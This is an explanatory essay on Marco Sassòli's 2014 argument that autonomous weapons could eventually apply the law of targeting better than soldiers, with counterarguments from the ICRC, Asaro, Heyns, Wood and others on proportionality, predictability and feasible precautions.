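# Marco Sassòli's 2014 defense of autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law

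## The law of targeting and the debate before 2014

Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, specializes in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Sassòli (2014) argued that weapons that select and attack targets on their own might one day respect IHL better than soldiers do. The machines would first have to be able to perceive the legally relevant facts, apply the law to them and do nothing their makers did not want, he wrote. States would also have to agree on how several rules work when a machine carries out the attack.

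Sassòli came to the subject from humanitarian work, whereas several of the other lawyers who saw promise in autonomous weapons had worked for the American or Israeli armed forces. He served at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes respect for IHL, between 1985 and 1997, according to the Geneva Centre of Humanitarian Studies' staff profile, *Prof Marco Sassòli*. He was deputy head of its legal division, led its delegations in Jordan and Syria and coordinated protection work in the former Yugoslavia.

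### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Sassòli used a 2011 ICRC report's definition of autonomous weapons as those that "can learn or adapt" how they function as circumstances change. He added that such a weapon would ideally choose and engage targets without ongoing human intervention, in surroundings that nobody had structured for it beforehand. No weapon could do this in 2014, but he reported agreement that one might within twenty years.

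The ICRC has since adopted a broader definition, which no longer requires the weapon to learn. PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, quotes it as covering any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that the weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Phalanx gun on American warships, which fires by itself at incoming missiles within a set range of speeds and altitudes, meets the broad definition but not the narrow one. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already in use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians are present. This does not contradict Sassòli's remark that none existed, because he was using the narrow definition, which covers weapons that are harder to make lawful.

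People in this debate also sort weapons by whether a human is "in" the loop (ordering each attack), "on" the loop (supervising with the power to veto) or "out of" the loop (absent). Sassòli found the labels unhelpful, since somebody always at least builds and programs the machine. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013), the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, pointed out that a machine's decisions may take nanoseconds and rest on data its supervisor cannot see, which would leave the supervisor little practical ability to veto an attack.

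### The rules an attacker must follow

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, contains most of the rules on targeting. The United States and Israel never joined it. But in *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher of the US Naval War College accept that most of its rules on attacks reflect customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. In an example adapted from Heyns, a soldier at a checkpoint may have to tell a fighter in plain clothes from a civilian carrying a large piece of metal. A related rule protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. A rifleman who fired on the checkpoint a minute ago is no longer a lawful target once he drops his weapon and raises his hands.

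Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. If a mortar team fires from the roof of an apartment building, an attacker may lawfully strike it even knowing that residents will die, unless the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. That advantage may be large while the mortar is pinning down a retreating column and very small an hour later. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) describes weighing civilian harm against military advantage as comparing apples and oranges, with no accepted formula. American targeting officers sometimes use software to estimate the civilian harm from a given munition, but it does not estimate the military advantage.

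Precautions in attack are duties of care. A crew about to bomb a bridge must, as far as feasible, check that it is the right bridge, choose a smaller bomb or a quieter hour if that would spare civilians, and break off the attack if a bus drives onto it. Anderson and colleagues note that commanders fulfill most of these duties while planning an operation. They also suspect that precautions could be the hardest requirement for a machine operating on its own among civilians.

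Earlier still, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A shell filled with glass splinters that X-rays cannot detect would fail this review because it causes needless suffering. A virus would fail because nobody can contain its effects, as would a weapon that by design cannot be aimed at a military target. A rifle passes, even though a soldier can fire it into a crowd. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not disclose the result. In a passage reproduced in the ICRC's online casebook, Heyns notes that the United States, which is not a party to the protocol, set up formal reviews as early as 1947.

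Under the Martens Clause, people in situations the treaties do not cover remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. For example, an army that released a machine to hunt individual soldiers by their faces could not defend it merely by pointing out that no treaty mentions it. Advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons rely heavily on the clause, though lawyers dispute how much it can forbid by itself.

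### From Arkin's robots to the Geneva talks

Soldiers often break these rules. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, based a research programme on that fact. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* predicted that robots would behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire while a target remains uncertain. Engineers can give it better sensors than human eyes and ears, and leave out anger and fear. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Arkin also hoped robots would avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe, which he thought had contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also record and report their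 violations, and its presence might discourage some violations.

One of his examples appears in *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008), from ASIS, an association of security professionals. A robot aircraft finds a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered, and does not fire. Later it finds another tank in a more remote place and attacks.

For the human side of the comparison, Arkin used a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted mistreating noncombatants. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines thought that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. These results are bad, but they don't bear directly on targeting. "Mistreating" in the survey meant needlessly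 damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone, and there was no robot to compare with the troops. Arkin listed "daunting problems" that remained, including putting the law into a form a machine can reason with, recognising who is a combatant, and making clear who is responsible for a lethal machine. He thought it too early to tell whether the work would succeed.

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published "Losing Humanity", a 50-page report. In the summary issued with it, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. The two groups argued that such weapons could not meet the standards of IHL. In a counter-insurgency, for instance, a fighter may be recognisable only by conduct, and they doubted that a machine could read intentions.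 They also feared that nobody would answer for unlawful deaths, which would weaken the law's power to deter. And they saw human emotion as a safeguard, whereas Arkin had seen it as a cause of crimes. Both can be right, since fear and revenge lead to killings and compassion sometimes prevents them, but Arkin's figures covered only the harm that emotion causes.

Two days later, on 21 November, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input. Human Rights Watch used much the same definition. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment over the use of force. Amoroso, an international lawyer at the University of Cagliari, credits the directive and "Losing Humanity" together with spurring the wider debate.

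The word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's directive is loose enough to allow three different readings. In *US Take Lead Against Lethal Robotic Weapons* (2013), Human Rights Watch called the directive in effect the world's first moratorium, but one that senior officials could waive. Sassòli took it to mean that producers may not program machines to make the final decision about targets. Schmitt and Thurnher expected the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop. They argued that an enemy can jam the link to a remote operator, that a single Predator drone takes at least 55 people to run by some estimates, and that combat may become too fast for anyone to supervise.

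Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the Naval War College, had already replied to "Losing Humanity" in February 2013. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) wrote that he and Human Rights Watch usually found common ground, but had not this time. In the longer version, Schmitt and Thurnher distinguish between a weapon and its use. Some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, and existing law already forbids those. Others would be lawful weapons that a commander could use unlawfully, as with artillery. They considered a ban on the whole class premature because no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage, and states might give up a means of sparing civilians. But this uncertainty also weakens their case against a ban, since in 2013 the lives such weapons might save were as speculative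 as the lives they might take.

Heyns drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In his report of 9 April 2013, he observed that people know little about a technology's risks before it exists, and that once it exists, vested interests may block attempts to control it. He therefore asked every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, transferring, acquiring, deploying and using lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on a framework. He also asked the UN to convene a high-level panel. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, wanted a permanent ban.

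Heyns recommended a pause, but his reading of IHL was even-handed. He accepted that a robot, unlike a frightened soldier, can "shoot second". He thought a system that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the rules, while one that had to distinguish civilians from fighters in plain clothes might not. Much of his case for a pause did not depend on the law of targeting. He argued that states that risk no soldiers may go to war more readily, so total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. He also doubted that robots should hold the power of life and death over human beings, however well they performed.

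In April 2013 a coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On 30 May Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council and warned of "mechanical slaughter". According to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision, this was the first time states had discussed the subject in an international forum. In November, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records, the 117 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold an expert meeting in May 2014. States can add protocols on particular weapons to this UN treaty, and in 1995 they had used it to ban blinding lasers before any army deployed them. Sassòli, writing before the meeting, noted that it might lead to a sixth protocol. States continued to discuss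 the matter in Geneva for more than a decade.

### Sassòli and the opponents of a ban

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman published in the same volume of *International Law Studies*, a Naval War College journal. They also think that machines might fight with less harm to civilians, and they call a ban misguided. Their practical objection is that a highly automated weapon with a human override is nearly the same machine as a fully autonomous one. An army could reprogram the weapon to remove the override, and outsiders could hardly detect the change. States that refused to join a ban, or cheated, would gain the advantage. They also oppose a moratorium. Instead, they want states to clarify existing law through an international instrument, perhaps an expert manual, while governments adopt national policies and weapon makers and armed forces develop standards for testing and use.

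Anderson and colleagues differ from Sassòli partly on the order of steps. They consider existing law a sufficient framework for states to field weapons gradually, review each one and converge on common standards as they learn. They warn that starting treaty negotiations too early would lock governments into rigid positions. Sassòli holds that respecting IHL with these weapons depends on agreement about several rules, including who is responsible for the work of producers and programmers and how well a machine must perform compared with a human. Anderson and colleagues place responsibility on the commander who chooses the weapon. They also reject any preference in principle for a human over a machine, and with it the demand for "meaningful human control", the standard that a human must have more than nominal control over each use of force.

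Sassòli makes a stronger claim about proportionality than Anderson and colleagues do. He maintains that targeting decisions involve no subjective value judgments that a machine could not make. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether anyone will ever program a machine to apply the proportionality test in a city, and add that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can truly apply it either. If the programming fails, their argument still covers air combat over the ocean, missile defence at sea and tank battles in empty deserts, where few civilians are at risk. Sassòli's argument concerns weapons that work in open and changing surroundings, and if he is wrong about value judgments, better sensors and faster processors would not solve the problem.

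## The 2014 argument: why machines might obey the law better than soldiers

Sassòli was arguing about a weapon that nobody had built, and his conclusion depends on three assumptions. He put them most compactly in a summary for a meeting of experts in March 2014, which appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014). In outline, the argument runs:

1. Control: people can keep an autonomous weapon, even one that learns, from doing what its makers do not want.
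2. Capability: engineers may one day build a machine that perceives the facts the law makes relevant, and applies the law to them, as well as an average soldier does.
3. Objectivity: the law of targeting calls for an objective assessment of facts, and not for subjective value judgments that a machine could not make.
4. Conclusion: if all this is true, an attack by such a machine would have many advantages over one that people carry out directly, in distinction, proportionality and precautions alike.

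Sassòli based the control premise on the fact that IHL addresses only human beings, so a person has to answer for whatever the machine does. He held that people cannot remain responsible for conduct they could not predict, and therefore required that the weapon's behavior always be predictable.

Sassòli claimed little about capability, writing only that he could not exclude it, and he thought perceiving the relevant facts would be the main challenge. But control and capability would not be enough without objectivity, since even a machine that followed its instructions and detected every relevant fact might be unable to decide whether the deaths of four bystanders would be excessive.

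### The advantages he expected

Sassòli writes in the article that his first feeling about autonomous weapons was hope rather than skepticism, because he had seen many violations by humans in actual wars and never an atrocity by a robot. He admits that there were no such robots in those wars, so this is not evidence of how they would behave.

Sassòli writes that "only human beings can be inhuman" and that only they can deliberately disobey the rules they were taught. A robot does not hate, tire or go hungry. It also has no instinct to survive, which matters for targeting because people often kill to avoid being killed. A sentry who sees a car speeding toward a checkpoint may fire early out of fear for his life. A robot could let the car come closer and hold its fire until it had established that the target and the attack were legitimate. It could also take in more information at once than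 a person and process it faster. Sassòli suspects that weapons might become so quick and complex that the people directing them would be overwhelmed.

Little of this argument was new in 2014. Sassòli credits Arkin in his footnotes, and calls Arkin's book-length case for such robots powerful but "not always entirely convincing". The remark that robots do not rape comes from Heyns, who wanted a moratorium on such weapons.

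Sassòli relied more on an argument about where people make decisions. He argued that it is more reasonable to expect lawful conduct from someone who designs a weapon in a "peaceful workplace" than from a soldier on a battlefield. The designer has time to think and nobody is shooting at him, but he knows much less than the soldier about the situation in which the weapon will fire. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, told the same ICRC meeting that no programmer can anticipate every circumstance in which a weapon might use force. Ban advocates later objected that moving decisions to designers also does nothing to stop a government that wants to commit atrocities.

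Sassòli also expected that programming autonomous weapons would improve the law. Some rules are so vague that the protection they give depends on the values of whoever applies them. Engineers cannot build a vague rule into a machine, so states that wanted these weapons would have to settle what the rule means. This is plausible, but states could agree on a precise rule that protects civilians less than the vague one did.

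Sassòli argued that most objections of principle either misread IHL or fail once one compares autonomous weapons with the alternatives. For example, an artillery crew shelling a position may never see the people it kills. Asaro granted that the users of some existing weapons, including artillery, do not consciously pick out particular people, but he replied that a human being who understands the weapon and its likely effects still makes the targeting decision.

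### What he would have allowed in the meantime

Sassòli's advice for the present was far more cautious than his hopes for the technology. Without evidence of revolutionary technical progress, he wrote in the ICRC summary, it might be wise to use autonomous weapons only where no proportionality assessment is needed and the enemy consists of declared hostile forces in a high-intensity conflict. Under that limit, they could be used in a battle between armored brigades in an empty desert, but not on a patrol through a town where guerrillas live among the residents. He guessed that they would not be suitable for counterinsurgency for some time.

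Even in the desert, the machine could be deployed only if it could sense who was surrendering or otherwise *hors de combat*. This condition is demanding because a tank crew that climbs out with its hands up becomes protected within seconds, and a badly wounded man may be unable to signal. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC also stresses how quickly a person's status can change before a strike, and proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Sassòli would have permitted them against soldiers if the machine could recognize surrender. The condition hardly affects the defensive guns that navies already use against incoming missiles, since those targets are not people.

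### Control, and what "predictable" means

In May 2014 Sassòli presented his views to the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. He told the delegates that predictability was imperative, but that every weapon can malfunction. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, France then asked what "predictable" means and how predictable autonomous weapons are. France had already told the meeting that autonomy implies unpredictable actions and an ability to adapt, a definition under which no autonomous weapon could be predictable.

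A program is predictable in a strict sense if the same inputs always produce the same output. Darren Ansell of the University of Central Lancashire told the ICRC meeting that all safety-critical aircraft software of the time worked this way. Many of the better methods for classifying objects, planning and choosing between plans did not, and some relied on random processes. Regulators had no way to certify these methods for functions such as releasing weapons.

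But a program can be predictable in this sense and still surprise its users. Heyns said at the same meeting that computers do not act randomly, but they operate in surroundings so complex that nobody can foresee every interaction. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a leading opponent of these weapons, added at the CCW that the enemy adapts too. However thoroughly an army tests a weapon, the other side will look for situations the engineers did not anticipate.

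A more promising answer is to predict the limits of what a weapon can do rather than each of its acts. Sassòli left room for this when he wrote that it would be enough if people could at least limit the machine's autonomy to do what they do not want. Wareham records that Israel's delegation proposed something similar. People could confine a system to a certain territory, task or type of target, and program it to wait for a human when the situation was unclear.

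The ICRC has since worked out what this would require of a commander. Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where, so the commander must make sure that every strike it could carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. This may be feasible for a ship's missile-defense gun in open water. The captain does not need to know which missile the gun will fire at, as long as nothing else that matches its target profile will come within range.

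The ICRC believes that such an assessment is possible only under strict constraints. It also warns that a weapon whose functioning changes through learning after activation may be indiscriminate by nature. This is a problem for Sassòli because his narrow definition covers weapons of this kind. Machines simpler than the ones he was writing about are easier to control.

The reminder that every weapon can malfunction also does not fully answer the worry. Unlike a shell that lands in the wrong place because it is faulty, a machine that selects targets can be in working order and still pursue its task in a way its makers did not want.

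### Capability, then and now

Sassòli wrote in 2014 that no such weapon existed but that one could within twenty years, or by 2034. The ICRC's list of autonomous weapons already in use by armed forces in 2026 does not show that his prediction has come true, because the ICRC's definition is much broader than his. The list includes certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, and active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and shells on their way to a vehicle. It also includes land mines, which select their victims without human help but do not apply the law of distinction.

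Comparing the ICRC's own accounts from 2014 and 2026 is more informative, because it used much the same definition in both years. In 2014 it described the autonomous weapons then in use as mostly fixed in place and defensive, directed at objects rather than people, and confined to simple and predictable surroundings. Its 2026 description is similar, and almost all of the systems have a human supervisor who can intervene. But the ICRC now reports a trend toward looser constraints on where armed forces may use these weapons and against what, along with the development of swarms and the spread of AI into targeting.

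This is weak evidence about what machines can do, since armies may hold back a capable weapon out of caution. In *The Legality of Autonomous Weapons Systems Under International Humanitarian Law*, Amoroso regards it as widely accepted that weapons that select and attack targets by themselves are now technically feasible. Sassòli's premise also requires that they do it as well as an average soldier.

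*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends autonomous weapons, argues that critics define them too broadly and misunderstand what distinction requires. The objection has some merit, as the land mine suggests. But anyone who accepts a narrower definition cannot cite the good record of missile-defense guns as evidence that a machine could tell a fighter from a civilian.

In his talk, Ansell described the steps such a machine would have to take. Its sensors collect data, and software sorts the data into objects, usually with a level of confidence, such as 90% for a blue car. The machine combines many such classifications into an assessment of what is going on, draws up several plans and selects one. Errors can enter at every step and carry over into the next. For example, if three steps were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would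 be right only about 73% of the time.

Ansell was describing the technology of 2014, and machine perception has improved greatly since. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) reports that in 2017 the US military's Project Maven began using deep learning, a technique based on many-layered neural networks, to identify objects in drone video. Sassòli expected perception to be the main obstacle, so this progress makes his premise considerably more plausible than it was in 2014.

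Recognizing an object is only part of applying the law to it. A warship is a military objective wherever it is, but a school becomes one when a platoon uses it as a firing position, and may stop being one when the platoon leaves. The ICRC considers such cases especially hard for weapons that rely on a general target profile, because the answer depends on subtle cues in the context. Soldiers often get these cases wrong too, so someone would have to measure both in comparable situations to show that machines do so less often. Asaro told the ICRC's experts that an argument based on saving lives has to show that the good outcome is probable as well as possible, though Sassòli claimed only that it was possible.

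### Does the law of targeting require value judgments?

Kwik and Zurek observe that people who doubt engineers can ever design AI to comply with IHL usually point to the many variables, some of them subjective, in a legal decision in war. Sassòli's third premise responds to this doubt. If he is right, machines could in principle comply with every rule in the law of targeting.

The usual view, found in the work of several scholars and in military manuals, is that the proportionality assessment is partly subjective. In the ICRC summary, Sassòli asks whether this describes an unfortunate reality or what the law requires. Two commanders with the same information may well reach different answers about the same strike, but it does not follow that both answers are legally correct. He thought the decision should be as objective as possible, and wished that states would agree on a formula for proportionality,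 with indicators of what to count and what to leave out, for human operators as well as machines. In the same passage he concedes that decisions must be made case by case, and that modeling the infinite variety of situations may be a "perhaps insurmountable difficulty" for producers of genuinely autonomous weapons.

Take again the mortar team on the roof of an apartment building, and suppose software predicts that bombing it would kill six residents. That prediction is factual, and a machine might make it better than a person. The tactical effect of silencing the mortar is also partly factual, though it depends on the commander's plans. But neither fact determines how many deaths that effect can justify, so the formula would also need something like an exchange rate between the two.

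According to Wareham's summary, Sharkey told the CCW meeting that there is no quantitative way to balance military advantage against the loss of civilian life, and that proportionality requires the judgment of an experienced commander. This is a strong objection to autonomous weapons, but a weaker one to Sassòli's reading of the law. Courts routinely apply objective standards without a formula, for example when they decide whether a driver took reasonable care. The proportionality rule could be objective in the same sense, so that some answers are wrong even if the commander sincerely believed them. Sassòli may therefore be right that the law does not leave proportionality to personal values, and still have no rule that an engineer could program.

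States could agree on the missing rate for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The machine would then apply it without making value judgments of its own, as Sassòli wanted, but only because diplomats had made those judgments in advance for a whole class of attacks. Few governments seem likely to sign a document that states how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy a mortar.

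Asaro's objection would remain even if there were an agreed formula. He argued at the ICRC meeting that IHL implicitly requires moral reasoning before each attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to take precautions to protect civilians, and in his view they cannot do so without morally weighing the possible harm against military necessity. That means looking at a situation from conflicting perspectives, comparing values that have no common measure, and choosing a course they can take responsibility for. He admitted that people often do this badly, but he thought algorithms could not do it at all and could at best approximate human choices.

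Sassòli agreed that the rules are addressed only to human beings, including the precautions required of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But he thought those people could be far away, or decide well beforehand, as long as they set the parameters for the attack and made sure that the machine followed them and had the information it needed. So the two men differ over whether somebody must reason about each attack as it happens, or may reason in advance about a range of attacks.

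The treaty does not clearly establish whether human judgment is required. Asaro acknowledged that its drafters never envisioned a machine making the decision. Their wording could mean that they wanted human judgment every time, or merely that they wrote about humans because there was nobody else to write about. States and lawyers disagreed at the CCW meeting. Wareham reports that Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School disputed that compliance with IHL requires something inherent in human judgment. Sweden did not expect weapons to be able to make the necessary subjective decisions in the near future, and said that humans must continue to make targeting decisions.

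In 2026 the ICRC took a position closer to Asaro's. It maintains that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose context-specific human judgment, and that people cannot delegate these legal determinations to a machine. But it accepts that a commander may sometimes make the judgment before switching the weapon on, if the constraints are tight enough, which is fairly close to Sassòli's idea of parameters set in advance. They differ mainly on how much circumstances may change between the judgment and the strike.

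Ioannis Kalpouzos, a lecturer at City Law School in London, objects to the ideal of objectivity. *Double Elevation* (Kalpouzos 2020) describes a long-standing wish to use military technology to rise above one's enemy and also above oneself. The second wish rests on the idea that humanity causes inhumanity, and that removing the human is the best hope of humane war. Sassòli's line that only human beings can be inhuman fits this description almost exactly. Kalpouzos thinks lawyers assist this process when they treat law as logic that could in principle be reduced to an algorithm. He wants a law of war that has room for emotion, imagination and the judgment of a person in a particular situation. Because this is a claim about what the law should be, it doesn't refute Sassòli's reading of current law. But Sassòli still needs to defend his preference for objectivity, since compassion is subjective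 too. Kalpouzos does not side with the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which he expects to fail and thinks may address the wrong problem.

Marco Roscini, of the University of Westminster, addresses the engineering problem more directly, but for a different rule, proportionality in self-defense. Under that rule, a state's armed response as a whole must be justifiable as a defense against the attack it suffered, whereas the targeting rule applies to individual attacks. Roscini argues that notions so abstract and dependent on context would be very difficult to translate into computer code. Even if someone managed it, he expects as many challenges as advantages. But he partly supports Sassòli's side, since he thinks AI could make more objective assessments than people do, with less influence from emotion, and could help predict blast radius and civilian casualties. This point applies fairly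 directly to targeting, because both tests involve estimating civilian harm. His doubt about code applies less surely, because a decision about a whole war involves political questions that a strike on one mortar does not.

Engineers could get around the missing formula by using machine learning to train a system on thousands of past decisions. But the system would then learn what commanders have in fact treated as excessive, and Sassòli wanted the law to set a higher standard than their practice. It would also be harder to predict than a system that follows a written formula, and he had made predictability a condition of using the weapon.

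## The legal questions Sassòli left open

### Targets that lose their value

The proportionality rule would require an autonomous weapon to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage at the time it fired, and Sassòli thought the advantage would be harder to estimate. In his 2014 ICRC summary, he could imagine a robot that sensed the danger to civilians around a target. But the advantage of destroying the target depends on the commander's plans and on how the fighting develops on both sides, and these change constantly. Unless the expected effects on civilians were negligible, he wrote, even a perfectly programmed machine could not apply the rule without people continually updating it. He called this the most serious IHL argument against weapons that remain fully autonomous for long periods.

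Suppose an army launches a drone at noon to find and destroy a radar at the edge of a village, expecting the strike to kill four people in the house next door. The radar covers the route that forty of the army's aircraft will fly on a raid that night, so the commander correctly judges that four deaths would not be excessive. At two o'clock headquarters cancels the raid. At three the drone finds the radar. Four people are still in the house, and everything the drone can detect matches what its operators expected. But the strike would now be unlawful, because it would kill four people for almost no advantage. No camera could have detected the change, because it was a decision made at the army's own headquarters.

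Sassòli writes in the abstract of his 2014 article that an autonomous weapon needs updates to determine what counts as a military objective. A military radar remains one, but a bridge may qualify only because an enemy column is about to cross it. If the column turns around, the bridge may become a civilian object again, and attacking it would then be unlawful even with nobody nearby.

The ICRC tries to solve the problem before launch. In its position paper, published in October 2025 and later updated, it treats an attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon, since nobody makes a legal judgment after that. It acknowledges that others disagree, but points to a CCW protocol that applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. On this view, the commander had to consider at noon whether headquarters might cancel the raid. The ICRC would also let autonomous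 weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships. That limit would rule out the bridge but would not protect the people beside the radar, which is one reason the ICRC also wants short missions and no civilians in the area.

States also disagree about how much military advantage an attacker may count. Several, including France, Germany and the United States, assess the advantage from an attack as a whole rather than from each part. The ICRC accepts this for a concerted operation with defined limits. If loitering munitions destroy several radars as part of one attack on an air-defense system, the commander may judge each strike in light of the whole attack. Unrelated strikes by the same weapon each need their own justification. Updating the assessment matters more under this approach, because canceling one part of an operation can lower the value of all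 the others.

Amoroso divides the proportionality assessment into three steps: estimating the harm, evaluating the advantage, and deciding whether the harm would be excessive. He thinks only the first suits a machine reasonably well and finds the third the hardest to program, whereas Sassòli worried most about the second. He observes that even supporters of autonomous weapons, including Schmitt and Thurnher, would leave the whole judgment to people, typically while they plan the attack. But a plan can go out of date within hours. Engineers could make a drone stand down whenever updates stop arriving, but an enemy could then disable it by jamming the link, and resistance to jamming was one of Schmitt and Thurnher's reasons for wanting autonomy.

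### How good the machine must be

Sassòli held autonomous weapons to the standard of the average soldier. According to the ICRC summary, he allowed a weapon's advantages and disadvantages to be assessed overall, but required this assessment for every attack. The weapon would have to detect when it could not meet the standard and signal that a human should carry out the attack instead.

For example, suppose soldiers strike an unlawful target in 10% of attacks, day or night, while a machine does so in 2% of attacks by day and 25% at night. If 900 of 1,000 attacks take place by day, the machine would make 18 errors by day and 25 at night, for a total of 43, compared with 100 for soldiers. A defense ministry could truthfully announce that the machine errs less than half as often as soldiers, but under Sassòli's test, the army still could not use it at night. If the army followed the test, using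 the machine by day and soldiers at night, it would make 28 errors.

The difference between day and night is a realistic concern, and the ICRC wants users to understand how the time of day, the weather and enemy countermeasures affect a weapon's sensors. But a single attack has no error rate, so an army has to estimate one from a group of similar attacks and decide which attacks count as similar. An error rate for all night attacks may obscure terrible results in fog, but there may be only two attacks in the whole war that took place at night, in fog and near a market. Sassòli asked for agreed parameters for the comparison, and these would have to specify how narrowly to define each group of attacks.

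They would also have to settle which soldier to compare the weapon with. Nathan Wood, a researcher at the Hamburg University of Technology, discusses this in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the Texas National Security Review. He relies on the Rendulic Rule, a standard from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which commanders are judged by the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can often see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, but a pilot strafing the same trench cannot, and the law does not require him to. So a small drone that flies into the trench might pass easily if its makers compare it with the pilot, and fail if they compare it with the infantryman. The infantryman seems the fairer choice, because the drone gets close enough to detect what he would see if its makers give it adequate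 sensors.

Others want a higher standard than Sassòli's average, which includes soldiers who panic. *Filling the Empty Box*, from the European Society of International Law, requires the machine to at least match a "competent and conscientious human soldier". Heyns told the ICRC meeting that the law requires machines to do at least slightly better than people, since attackers must minimize civilian casualties. He expected machines would have to do much better in practice, partly because people hold medical specialists, and technology in general, to higher standards, and partly because a machine that killed civilians would cause outrage.

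However, a higher standard can lead to more deaths. In the example above, suppose the most careful soldiers err in only 1% of attacks. The machine would then fail the stricter test by day as well, and the army would send its ordinary soldiers, who err five times as often as the machine. The stricter test protects civilians only if the army can send the careful soldiers instead, or if engineers improve the machine in response.

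### What counts as a feasible precaution

Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. Sassòli argued in the ICRC summary that this means what is feasible for the people using the machine, however far away they are, and not what the machine itself can do. For example, a munition might home in on trucks by radar and have no camera. If its operators have a second drone that could check whether a family is sheltering beside the truck, they cannot excuse a failure to check by pointing to the munition's lack of a camera. Sassòli also thought a machine might make feasible some precautions that a soldier could not take. A robot could walk up to a window and look inside, for example.

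The ICRC agrees that a machine's limits are no excuse, and applies this to the choice of weapon. An autonomous weapon may act too fast for anyone to intervene, or make it impossible to warn residents. If the attacker could feasibly use another weapon that allows an intervention or a warning, it may have to do so. A technical safeguard, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, also does not satisfy the duty by itself.

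Wood uses the same rule to argue that an army must sometimes choose the autonomous weapon. He imagines an enemy command center next to an office building in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, are inside the command center. The target is so valuable that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the command center and slightly endanger the office workers. A small armed drone would recognize the soldiers by their uniforms and kill them, but it would also kill three to five of the civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that choosing the bomb would be illegal because the drone would kill fewer civilians.

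One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone aims at her. Wood replies that machines execute processes and do not attack anyone, and that the person who deploys the drone directs it at the command center, just as he would direct the bomb. If the drone were unlawful because it cannot tell cleaners from soldiers, the bomb would be unlawful too, since it cannot distinguish at all.

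Whether this reply succeeds depends on what counts as an attack. If the whole mission is one attack on a building, Wood is probably right. But the ICRC counts a separate attack each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object. Under that definition, the drone's operator launches several attacks on civilians and knows beforehand roughly how many there will be. Wood and the ICRC agree that only people can attack and that the decisive moment is when someone deploys the weapon, but they disagree about how many attacks that person has then launched.

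The example also leaves out other options. If the drone can send back pictures, a human operator could look at each person before it fires and might notice the mop. Article 57 would then favor the remotely operated drone over both of Wood's weapons. His argument is strongest where the enemy jams communications or where the fighting is too fast for an operator to keep up.

Whether Article 57 requires human judgment at all is still in dispute. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that it does not. He reads the article as prescribing an analysis, which machines may one day carry out as well as people or better. He adds that states disagree too much about human involvement for anyone to claim that the law already requires it. The ICRC, however, cites a 2019 report in which the CCW's group of government experts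 called human judgment "essential" for ensuring that the use of these weapons complies with the law. That statement weakens Jensen's account of what states have accepted, but it does not refute his argument, because a government could endorse it and mean only that a person must decide when and where to deploy the weapon.

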